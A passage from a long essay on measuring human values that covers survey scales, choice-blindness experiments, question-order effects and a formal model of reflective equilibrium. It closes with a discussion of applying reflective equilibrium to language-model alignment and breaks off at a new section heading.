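The questionnaire doesn't mention values, because people may not have put theirs into words. But researchers must assume that a respondent will say she is like the people described who share her goals. A smoker who reads about a woman who loves pleasure might say "like me" because she indulges herself every day, or "not like me" because she wishes she didn't.

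### What the cross-national studies found

Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions of a questionnaire. They analyzed the answers with multidimensional scaling, which places two values close together on a map if people's ratings of them rise and fall together. On the map for all the groups combined, the 19 values were in exactly the predicted order. The questionnaire measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. The samples were uneven because local researchers recruited whomever they could for their own projects. In Costa Rica, Georgia and Vietnam, the average participant was about 20. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this variety made a common pattern harder to find. That is fair, but young people who answer questionnaires for researchers may be more alike across countries than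 the general populations are.

Single groups can fit less well. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* started its mapping program from the predicted circle, which should have favoured the theory, but only 12 of the 19 values ended up in their predicted positions. The two kinds of benevolence swapped places with kinds of universalism and security. Johnny Fontaine and colleagues compared 38 countries in 2008 and found larger departures from the circle in less developed ones. The broad oppositions have held up better than the exact borders between neighbouring values, which can be hard to tell apart. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, conformity and tradition did not form separate regions, and the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey, a regular poll across Europe, separates only seven of the original ten values.

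Part of the opposition between values comes from how the ratings are adjusted. Some people call everything important, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all of her ratings. Her adjusted scores then add up to zero, so if some are high, others must be low. With ten values that vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −1/9, whatever people care about. But the adjustment doesn't determine which values are opposite each other, so the order around the circle is still a real finding.

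According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky based the theory partly on answers to a survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach had designed in the 1970s. The theory's fit with those answers is weak evidence for it, because they helped shape it. But the answers that researchers collected decades later in Ghana or Iceland could have contradicted it. Someone who rejects the theory could still accept those later answers and the arithmetic, so they provide an independent check on how people's ratings fit together.

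### From ratings to behaviour

If values guide people's lives, the ratings should predict what people do. Anat Bardi and Schwartz examined this in *Values and Behavior* (2003) by comparing the ratings with people's reports of how often they did various things and, for some participants, with reports from partners or peers. Ratings of stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure hides the effect of some values. For instance, nearly everyone is polite to colleagues, including people who care little about conformity.

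This explanation may well be true, but it protects the theory, because a strong relation between benevolence and behaviour counts as a success and a weak one can be put down to pressure. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure the pressure separately and check whether benevolence predicts behaviour better where the pressure is weaker.

The circle also predicts that if smokers rate hedonism higher than non-smokers do and security lower, the differences for the other values will fall in between, in their order around the circle. Even if this were correct, it would not show which purchases, if any, a particular smoker made against her values. She may rate both pleasure and safety highly, and the questionnaire covers general goals, not particular purchases.

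### Construct validity

Psychologists have no better measure of values to check Schwartz's questionnaire against, and they have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to test such a scale anyway. The psychologist writes down what the theory implies about the thing he wants to measure: what causes it, what it causes, and which groups should have more of it. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of claims a nomological network. He then checks whether the scores behave as the network predicts. Each success supports both the scale and the theory. After a failure, the fault may lie in the scale, the theory or the design of the study, and he needs further tests to find out which.

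Schwartz's network includes the circle, the links with behaviour, and predictions about particular groups and attitudes. He expected people who value tradition and conformity to be the least willing to say that gay people should be free to live as they wish, and answers from more than 35,000 Europeans matched this prediction. He also expected older people to care more about security and less about stimulation, because they find it harder to cope with change.

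A scale can pass many such tests without measuring values. Schwartz's circle may instead reflect the meanings of words. Anyone who understands "exciting" and "customary" knows that they suggest opposing things, and she may answer accordingly even if neither matters much to her. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used only software that compared the wording of questions to explain 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in the response patterns of several surveys about work and leadership. The method did much less well on a personality test, and it would be useful to know how much of Schwartz's circle it could reproduce. If it reproduced the whole circle, the cross-national studies would mostly show that people in different countries understand the questions.

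People may also describe a flattering picture of themselves. That picture could be stable, and it could colour their reports of their own behaviour. Reports from partners are better evidence, since a partner has less reason to share the illusion. Schwartz himself says that people tend to raise the importance of values they can easily pursue and lower the importance of most values they can't. A smoker who has failed to quit five times might come to rate her health as less important, either because she really values it less or as a way of consoling herself.

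Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a network of correlations can't make a test valid. In their view, a test measures something only if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. By that standard, the evidence for Schwartz's scale is good but incomplete. The scores are too orderly to be noise, and they are related to what people do, so habits of speech are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Whether the cause of the scores should be called "values" depends partly on what it means to value something. If it means judging that thing important, asking people is a fairly direct measure. If it means choosing it, the weak results for security and benevolence count against the questionnaire.

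### Asking people whether the account is right

A simpler test is to show someone an account of her values and ask whether it is correct. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a method they call Moral Graph Elicitation. Their participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive requests to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. A chatbot asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then asked about her own past choices. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what she pays attention to when she makes such choices. Participants could ask for changes to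 their cards. They also read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. These answers produced a map of 85 values, called the moral graph.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. They rated, for example, how well the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and the top two points on a five-point scale counted as agreement. People who had begun with political slogans were as satisfied as everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues also had two similar groups of 300 people vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. Those groups gave lower ratings on every relevant question, so participants do not just approve of whatever process they have completed.

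The method would have failed by its own standard if half the participants had said that the cards missed the point. The figure therefore shows that most people did not find the outcome alien, but not that they would have rejected a different card. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment in which 39 students received what they took to be individual assessments of their personalities. They had all received the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

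Two other results from Klingefjord and colleagues bear on this worry. When their software judged that somebody else had already written an equivalent card, it showed the participant that card in place of her own, and 95 per cent said such cards represented them well. Either the software was good at matching people or the cards were easy to agree with. Participants also picked, from a mixture of cards, those they thought would be wise to apply to their chosen request. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that request and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The cards could instead be too general to reveal much, if the same card suits both abortion and homework, but participants turned down most of what they saw, so they were not agreeing to everything. A better test would mix a participant's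 own card with cards from people who disagree with her, and see whether she could find hers.

The method also depends on a definition of values. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. One participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder. Under this definition her statement was a slogan, and the chatbot looked for a value behind it. It arrived at a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She said the card was exactly right for Christian users, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. The chatbot explained that the card concerned only her own values, and she refused it. Asked once more, she accepted it "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked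 her and ended the interview without revising the card. Someone who counts her belief about murder among her values would say that the card left out what she cared about most.

On Monday the smoker might sincerely endorse a card about enjoying small pleasures without apology, and on Tuesday one about living to see her grandchildren. An interviewer would have to make her choose between them to learn anything about what her values imply about smoking, and her choice might depend on how he posed it.

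### When the question changes the answer

In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let in Communist reporters and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. About 36 per cent said yes. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had first answered a question about whether Russia should let in American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55 and 75 per cent. They found a similar effect when they asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. 61 per cent said yes, but only 48 per cent did if they had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Moral training doesn't seem to prevent this, since the order of questions affects professional philosophers' answers too.

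People who have just claimed a right for American reporters notice that fairness requires the same for the other side, so their answer to the second question may be more considered than if they had been asked it first. But to say which answer shows what they really value, a researcher has to decide whether the earlier question reminded them of something they care about or pushed them into an answer. A clinic has to make the same judgment if it asks the smoker about her lungs before asking whether she wants to quit.

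### Defending an answer one never gave

Lars Hall and Petter Johansson of Lund University study what they call choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard. Participants rated moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor people's e-mail. When they folded back the first page, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper carrying some of the statements and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state ought to forbid mass surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that it ought to permit it. The experimenter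 then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent of participants let at least one stand. On average, the trick moved an undetected answer by 4.4 points. Even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, 31 per cent of the reversals went undetected. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at detecting reversals than others. Three judges who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

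Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude either that these attitudes were never real or that the rating scale was meaningless. The first conclusion would imply that half of Sweden has no opinion on the country's best-known moral controversies, and the second would discredit many other surveys. The researchers suggest instead that people may be more open to the other side of a hard question than they realise.

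Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar trick in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential election. Face to face, 56 people noticed 40 per cent of the altered answers. Online, 3,106 people noticed 45 per cent, although the program moved answers only just past the midpoint. The experimenters also told participants that, judging by their answers, they were closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 changed their vote, and online the share who did was about the same as in a control group. An earlier Swedish experiment had shifted voting intentions, but the Argentine voters were much surer of their candidate than of their opinions on single issues. They were also less confident in the altered answers, including those they did not correct. The smoker's wish to quit could likewise be firmer than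 the reasons she gives for it.

Some of the apparent blindness may be politeness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs. Eight times per person, the computer then showed the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they recognised most of the rest, bringing the total spotted to 92 per cent, and made few false accusations. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened during swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten participants never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight admitted making up reasons for the photograph in front of them.

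It isn't clear how far this applies to moral opinions. Hall and colleagues asked their participants increasingly pointed questions afterwards and counted anyone who claimed to have felt that something was wrong, which added only about 4 percentage points to the detection rate. But to answer honestly, a participant had to admit that she had just argued for something she didn't believe, which is more embarrassing than admitting that she had praised the wrong photograph.

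A woman may accept a mistaken account of her values because she missed the mistake or because she noticed it and kept quiet. Which explanation is right matters less when endorsement is used as a test, since she endorses the mistaken account either way. Raters of AI systems' answers are just as accommodating. In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 raters let 91 per cent of swaps pass. Interviewers could guard against this by occasionally showing people a deliberately wrong account. If a participant rejects the wrong accounts, her acceptance of the others is stronger evidence that they are right.

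### Asking again

The obvious remedy is to ask more than once, on different days, in different orders and with the wording reversed, and to trust only the answers that stay consistent. Some evidence suggests this could help. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a Singaporean experiment in which swapping people's choices of faces changed their later preferences for some minutes but not for days or weeks.

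Repeated answers also need interpretation. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that interviewed the same Americans three times, at two-year intervals. On whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business, their answers changed about as much over two years as over four. If 60 of 100 smokers have a settled view about quitting and the other 40 answer by tossing a coin, about 20 will change their answer between any two interviews, however long the gap. If instead each smoker has a 20 per cent chance of changing her mind every two years, about 20 will give a different answer after two years and about 32 after four. Converse's data resembled the first case, and he concluded that most people had no real opinion on this issue.

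Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that people with firm opinions would produce the same pattern if the question was so vague that they understood it differently each time. Asking a clearer question partly tests this. If people's answers stop changing, the vague wording was the cause. If their answers keep changing, they may have no settled view, or the new question may still be too vague.

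Asking people repeatedly removes the chance effects of order and mood, but not the errors they make every time. A smoker who always tells doctors what they want to hear will give the same answer at every appointment.

### Signs of lying

An online post, *Using lying to detect human values*, proposes a way to detect when someone claims a value they don't have. People can often tell from grimaces and hesitations. The post suggests training an AI system to recognise lies about facts, where a trainer can check the truth, and then running it on statements about values. This assumes that lying about values looks like lying about facts, an assumption the post openly describes as normative. The post defends this assumption by arguing that each of us carries a model of our own values, so that they feel to us like facts, and that we use the same model to understand other people.

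Researchers could test part of this by asking volunteers to argue sincerely for some positions and insincerely for others, then checking whether a detector trained on factual lies can tell the difference. People on both sides of the argument about the smoker could accept the result. The detector would have to do better than people. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from some 24,000 judges in 2006 and found that the judges told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Physical measurements may do somewhat better. Grassi and colleagues used pupil size alone to tell whether the computer had swapped a photograph, and were right in 65.5 per cent of trials.

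A reliable lie detector could show survey researchers whether smokers who say they want to quit are only being agreeable. It might also separate people who failed to notice a reversed answer from those who noticed and played along. But a reader of the post objects that it wouldn't catch most people who claim values they don't have, because they aren't lying. They believe that they are kind and love animals, and they overlook whatever they do to the contrary.

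Watching people sometimes makes it obvious that they don't value what they say they value, as with a man who says he loves animals but starves his dog. It isn't obvious with the smoker, because an observer who calls her sincerely wrong about herself is again trusting her purchases over her words.

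## Reflective equilibrium as a test

Surveys and interviews record what people think when asked, but many philosophers prefer a method that lets a person revise her answers. In reflective equilibrium, she compares her moral judgements about cases with general principles, and changes whichever she finds less convincing until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Anyone who defends a moral principle by testing it on examples is probably using some version of it.

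The obvious worry is that someone who may change both her principles and her judgements can always make them agree.

### Working through a case

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of inference. We amend a rule if it allows an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

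Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a second case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a bridge into its path. In a third, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent person and has her executed. A woman thinks that the bystander may divert the trolley, but that nobody may push the man and the judge may not frame anyone.

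Rawls would first ask whether these are considered judgements, which a person makes without hesitation when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The woman can easily meet these conditions when she thinks about trolleys, but the smoker can hardly meet them when she judges her own smoking, because she always has a stake in the answer.

The woman then looks for a principle that explains her judgements. "Never kill one person to save five" fits her judgements about the bridge and the judge but forbids diverting the trolley. She can abandon the principle, restrict it, or decide that she was wrong about the trolley. If she only wants a principle that fits her initial judgements, with a few small corrections, she will reach a narrow reflective equilibrium.

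Rawls, and later the philosopher Norman Daniels, preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other subjects. For example, brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people think about pushing the man than when they think about diverting the trolley. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that humans evolved to recoil from violence at close range, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until a century or two ago, and that this difference doesn't matter morally. If he persuades her, she may stop trusting her judgement about the bridge and conclude that it is right to kill one to save five in both cases. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

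### Describing a person or justifying a principle

Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. On this reading, the principles describe a person's moral sensibility, as a grammar describes a native speaker's sense of which sentences are correct. Suppose a researcher concludes from the woman's verdicts on twenty cases that she objects to creating a new danger but not to redirecting an existing one. He can test this by predicting her verdicts on twenty new cases. The check is independent because even someone who thinks her moral views are nonsense could accept the results.

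The check suits a narrow equilibrium better than a wide one. If she reads Singer between the two sets of cases and changes her mind, the researcher's account may have been right when she judged the first set but wrong by the second. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that leaving out her hesitant judgements could also distort the description. A man with far-right views might feel a faint pull towards equality that he can't put into words, and an account that omitted it would make him look more consistent than he is.

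Most philosophers use the method to justify principles, and here the charge of circularity is serious. The procedure ends only when principles and judgements agree, whether or not the principles are true, so their agreement is no evidence of truth. Any support has to come from the judgements the woman started with, but these express the moral views in question. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is whichever does the most good, rejects her verdict on the bridge, so he has no reason to accept a principle because it fits that verdict.

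She might reply that her principle fitted nineteen of her twenty original judgements before she revised any of them. That would be more impressive than a fit she reached only after changing ten. But the utilitarian could agree that she had learned something about herself and still deny that she had learned anything about right and wrong.

### Daniels's independence constraint

Daniels thought that background theories could avoid the circularity if they had independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which they don't. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that guarantees everyone a minimum. He claims further support from two theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and the second is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply that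 nobody should be badly off at all. But his only reason for denying responsibility is his original conviction, so the theories give that conviction no further support.

Daniels's independence constraint rules this out by requiring that background theories not rest on the same judgements as the principles they support. The man would come closer to meeting it if he based his denial of responsibility on findings from physics and neuroscience about how people make decisions. Evidence that people do control their choices could then defeat his argument, which it couldn't before. Daniels argued that Rawls's theory of justice meets the constraint, because its accounts of what a person is and what morality is for do more than restate our judgements about justice.

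D. W. Haslett objected that a person could satisfy the constraint just by holding back some of her judgements about justice and using them to support a background theory. Carl Knight replied that this would fail, because the constraint applies to any judgement that supports the principle, whether or not she mentions it.

Michael DePaul considered the constraint superfluous, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgements isn't following the method. But people can also reuse a judgement without noticing. Daniels also worried that a principle might fit someone's judgements by accident, as a scientific generalisation can fit every observation so far without being a law. DePaul suggested testing the principle on more cases, and Margaret Holmgren suggested combining both approaches. Holmgren's suggestion seems best. More cases will expose an accidental fit, but if all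 the woman's judgements share a bias, her judgements about the extra cases will share it too, and she will need some other kind of evidence to detect it.

A theory that meets the constraint may still not provide an independent check. Daniels allows background theories to rest on moral judgements as long as they are different ones, and an opponent may reject those too. Rawls regards people as free and equal, which a believer in natural hierarchy would dispute, along with everything Rawls builds on it. Singer's argument has the same weakness. Anyone can accept the brain scans, but the claim that closeness has no moral importance is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks it wrong to push the man may deny it.

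### A formal model

Critics have also complained that nobody had said exactly what the method requires. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a model that a computer can run. The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles. The model scores her commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1.

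Account is how closely her theory matches her commitments:

A = 1 − (*a*/*N*)²

*N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. The value of *a* is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has taken no position.

Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot:

S = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

Here *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.

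Faithfulness is how much of her starting point she has kept:

F = 1 − (*f*/*N*)²

where *f* is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. The achievement function combines the three measures, using weights that add up to 1:

Z = α<sub>A</sub>A + α<sub>S</sub>S + α<sub>F</sub>F

The program holds her commitments fixed and finds the highest-scoring theory, then holds that theory fixed and finds the highest-scoring commitments. It repeats these steps until neither changes anything. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

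The trolley case needs four sentences:

1. The judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
2. The bystander may divert the trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
3. Nobody may push the fat man off the bridge to save the five workmen.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. The woman starts with sentences 1, 2 and 3 as her commitments. If the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the program first adopts sentence 4 as her theory. Although this theory contradicts one of her commitments, it scores 0.942, while a theory that lists all three commitments scores 0.909. The program then brings her commitments into line with the theory, so she accepts sentence 4 and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Her score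 rises to 0.994 and the process stops.

The table compares this result with an equilibrium in which she keeps her original verdicts and rejects sentence 4.

| | Gives up sentence 2 | Keeps sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Final commitments | 1, not 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, not 4 |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
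| Score with weights 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.972 | 0.975 |

With the weights in the last row, she keeps her verdict on the trolley. Neither her judgements nor logic determines which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues mention several ways to choose them, including finding weights that produce the results supporters of the method expect. Anyone who chose the weights this way could no longer cite those results as evidence that the method works.

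The outcome also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose we add a fifth, that a person may redirect an existing danger towards fewer people but may not save lives by creating a new one. It implies all three of her original verdicts, so she could adopt it as her only principle, give up nothing and score a perfect 1. Without it, she would have rejected her verdict on the trolley only because nobody had thought of a better principle. This is a good reason to prefer a wide equilibrium, and a reason to treat any actual one as provisional.

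Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and that the score never falls along the way. This is progress by the model's own standard, but nothing in the model represents whether a moral claim is true, so a rising score can't show that the process is getting closer to the truth.

### Would people who reflect end up agreeing?

Later simulations ran the model on 26,000 setups, each with seven sentences, a handful of random arguments and a random set of starting commitments. Of these, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those reached only one. The same starting point therefore often led to just one equilibrium, even though the program broke ties at random and could have reached different ones.

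Different starting points on the same topic agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 648 pairs (27 per cent). But reflection did reduce conflict. The share of compatible pairs, in which someone could accept both sets of commitments without contradiction, rose from about 7 per cent to about 31 per cent. Most of the improvement probably came from systematicity, since the number of simple theories is limited and giving systematicity less weight made compatible results rarer. If people agree because they share a preference for simplicity, their agreement is weak evidence that they have found the truth.

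Another set of simulations tried every possible starting point on each of 30 topics. In a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria. This counts against critics who suspect that there are as many equilibria as starting points. But in all 30 topics, every sentence in one equilibrium was negated in another, so someone who wanted to defend a particular claim could always have found a starting point that led to it.

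Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community of ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each person's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When her intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, put off the case, change the typical case or change the limit. She never reverses a decision about a case.

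Suppose two people agree that a typical wrongful lie profits the liar, harms the listener, answers a sincere question and is told in private. They count a lie as wrong if it differs from this in at most one respect. They then hear of a lie that harmed someone who asked sincerely, but was told in public and brought the liar no profit. It differs in two respects, yet both feel that it was wrong. To fit this judgment, one decides that a typical wrongful lie brings the liar no profit, and the other decides that it is told in public. Each has made the smallest change that works. But if they next hear of a harmful private lie that brought no profit and answered no question, the first will condemn it and the second won't.

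When the ten people started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. They agreed much more when they started with the same rule, considered the cases in the same order and resolved conflicts in similar ways, but even then they could reach different equilibria. The more intuitions they had, the more they disagreed, because each conflict between a rule and an intuition was another chance to choose differently.

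These results are compatible with the simulations in which reflection reduced conflict, because those simulations began with random and mostly incompatible commitments, which left plenty of disagreement to remove. People who start with the same rule already agree, so reflection can only preserve or reduce their agreement. None of the simulated people talk to one another, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through contact, as when courts follow one another's precedents.

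These percentages don't estimate how often real people would agree, because the sentences in the random setups have no content, whereas real people start with much in common, such as the belief that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Real topics also involve far more than seven sentences. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They drew no general conclusions about how well any version performs. The simulations can still refute sweeping claims, for instance that careful reflection must bring everyone to the same view, or that it never brings anyone closer together.

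### Absurd but coherent views

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who believes that morality requires killing people at random. He is calm, well informed and confident, and has no personal interest in the matter, so his belief is a considered judgement by Rawls's standards. If his other beliefs fit this one, or he revises them until they do, he can reach equilibrium without giving it up.

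This case is an objection to the claim that reaching equilibrium justifies a principle. It doesn't affect the psychological reading, because the man's principles correctly describe his horrifying values. Defenders of the method reply that he has to face every relevant argument before he reaches a wide equilibrium, and that few people would still hold such a view afterwards. They also argue that nobody could exclude his judgement in advance without relying on moral standards that the method is supposed to examine. Thomas Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone has carried out the method conscientiously and still deny that his principles are justified.

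Scanlon's reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that equilibrium isn't enough for justification. Knight compares the killer to a scientist who follows the usual procedures but won't give up creationism. Other scientists can confront the creationist with fossils, whose age doesn't depend on anyone's religious views. The killer's critics can correct his factual mistakes, but Kelly and McGrath's example doesn't require him to have made any.

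Kelly and McGrath suggest starting only with judgements a person is justified in holding. This would exclude the killer, but someone would have to know which judgements are justified before reflecting, which is the problem of the criterion again.

### Is the method empty?

Singer objects that wide reflective equilibrium can absorb any criticism. If he shows that evolution has distorted our judgements about the footbridge case, defenders can reply that a thorough deliberator would have taken this into account. The method then amounts to considering everything relevant, and Singer calls it "close to vacuous".

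Scanlon accepts most of this, but says the method still forbids declaring one class of judgements justified before the process begins, or excluding a class of considered judgements from it. Although these rules conflict with some philosophers' methods, they don't specify what result would count against a principle, as a test must. The formal model does specify this, but only after someone has chosen the weights and the sentences.

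### Order effects among philosophers

Reflection could also go wrong if a person's considered judgements depend on things she thinks are irrelevant. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on moral puzzles, including trolley cases. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' answers. Neither encouraging them to reflect nor expertise in the topic reduced these effects.

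This is a difficulty for the method because the philosophers were well informed and probably calm, and they had nothing to gain, so their answers met Rawls's conditions about as well as any could. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium includes psychology among its background theories, so a philosopher who learns about order effects can allow for them, just as a driver allows for a speedometer that reads too high.

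If a philosopher condones diverting the trolley when she considers that case first, but condemns it when she considers it after the case of pushing someone off a footbridge, she can tell that order affects her judgements. But she has no independent way to find out which verdict to correct. She could use only judgements that stay the same when the order changes, which would make her starting point more stable. The method might then have little to work with on the hardest questions, where people need it most.

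### Applying the method to language models

Since 2025, several writers have applied reflective equilibrium to language models. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, matches the stages of training to the stages of the method. The text a model first learns from supplies raw moral opinions. People's ratings of its answers filter these into something like considered judgements. In Constitutional AI, developers also write a list of principles, or constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, then learns from another model that ranks answers by them.

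Brophy hopes that a process like this could help justify a model's behaviour, beyond people's approval of its answers. He also acknowledges a limit to the comparison, since Rawls's deliberator may revise her principles when they conflict with her judgements, whereas a constitution often stays fixed while training changes the model. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between optimisation, which searches for the best solution to a goal already specified, and reflective equilibrium, which can revise the principles themselves.

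A model's agreement with its constitution may also fail the independence constraint. The AI company Anthropic says that the constitution for its model Claude "directly shapes Claude's behavior". If a constitution shapes a model's judgements in this way, their agreement with it, even across a thousand cases, shows that training worked but doesn't support the principles. Brophy acknowledges that a constitution is a set of instructions from the designers and lacks the independent support that Daniels demanded of a background theory.

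Anthropic has since published a new constitution, so its principles are less fixed than Brophy's description suggests. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with contributing to the document. Those contributions may have been useful, but if an earlier constitution had shaped the models' judgements, their approval of similar principles would partly reflect its influence. People who had no part in writing the principles would be better judges. A model not yet trained on a constitution would also be more independent, although it too would have learned from human writing.

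*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats reflective equilibrium as a procedure for making a language model's answers more coherent, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is encouraging for questions whose answers researchers can look up. A model that is mostly right about geography will usually correct a stray error when it makes its answers consistent. We can expect the same for moral questions only if we assume that the model's moral judgements are mostly right to begin with. If they aren't, the procedure can make them coherent but leave them wrong, as with Kelly and McGrath's killer.

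It is also unclear whether language models have considered judgements. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models gave different verdicts on the same moral dilemma when researchers repeated or slightly reworded the question, though newer models may be more consistent. The paper proposes measuring whether a model's verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and whether they change when a decisive detail does. But, as with Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary conditions, someone has to decide which details are irrelevant.

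*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test that requires less judgement. Models choose between military targets, and each choice violates one of two moral principles. The researchers first check whether the choices fit any ranking of seven such principles, then whether that ranking resembles a human one. Like the economists' test on purchases, the first check could expose circular preferences without requiring agreement on the right answers. Kelly and McGrath's killer could also pass it, since it requires only that choices be consistent.

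Language models might be more useful for helping people reflect. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that they could compare principles, point out inconsistent judgements and invent counterexamples. The smoker may believe that adults are free to risk their own lives, but also that she is wronging her children by smoking. A chatbot could ask her about a mother who climbs dangerous mountains, or a childless smoker who looks after his elderly parents. Her answers would be her own, and might surprise both her and anyone who had already decided what she values.

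Neuman also warns of "alignment-induced consensus". Training may teach a model to acknowledge every point of view and recommend a compromise, which can sound wise while hiding that people hold incompatible views. Such a chatbot might suggest that the smoker cut down to five cigarettes a day. If she agreed, it would be hard to tell whether she had resolved the conflict between her judgements or accepted the first reasonable-sounding way to stop thinking about it.

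## What people would value under better conditions

A person can reach reflective equilibrium and still be badly informed, because she has only reconciled the beliefs she already has. Many philosophers therefore appeal to idealised judgement, meaning what she would want or judge under better conditions, such as full information. Economists look for one version of this, called purified preferences. Some philosophers go further and hold that something is good for a person because she would want it under those conditions.

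### Lonnie and the glass of milk

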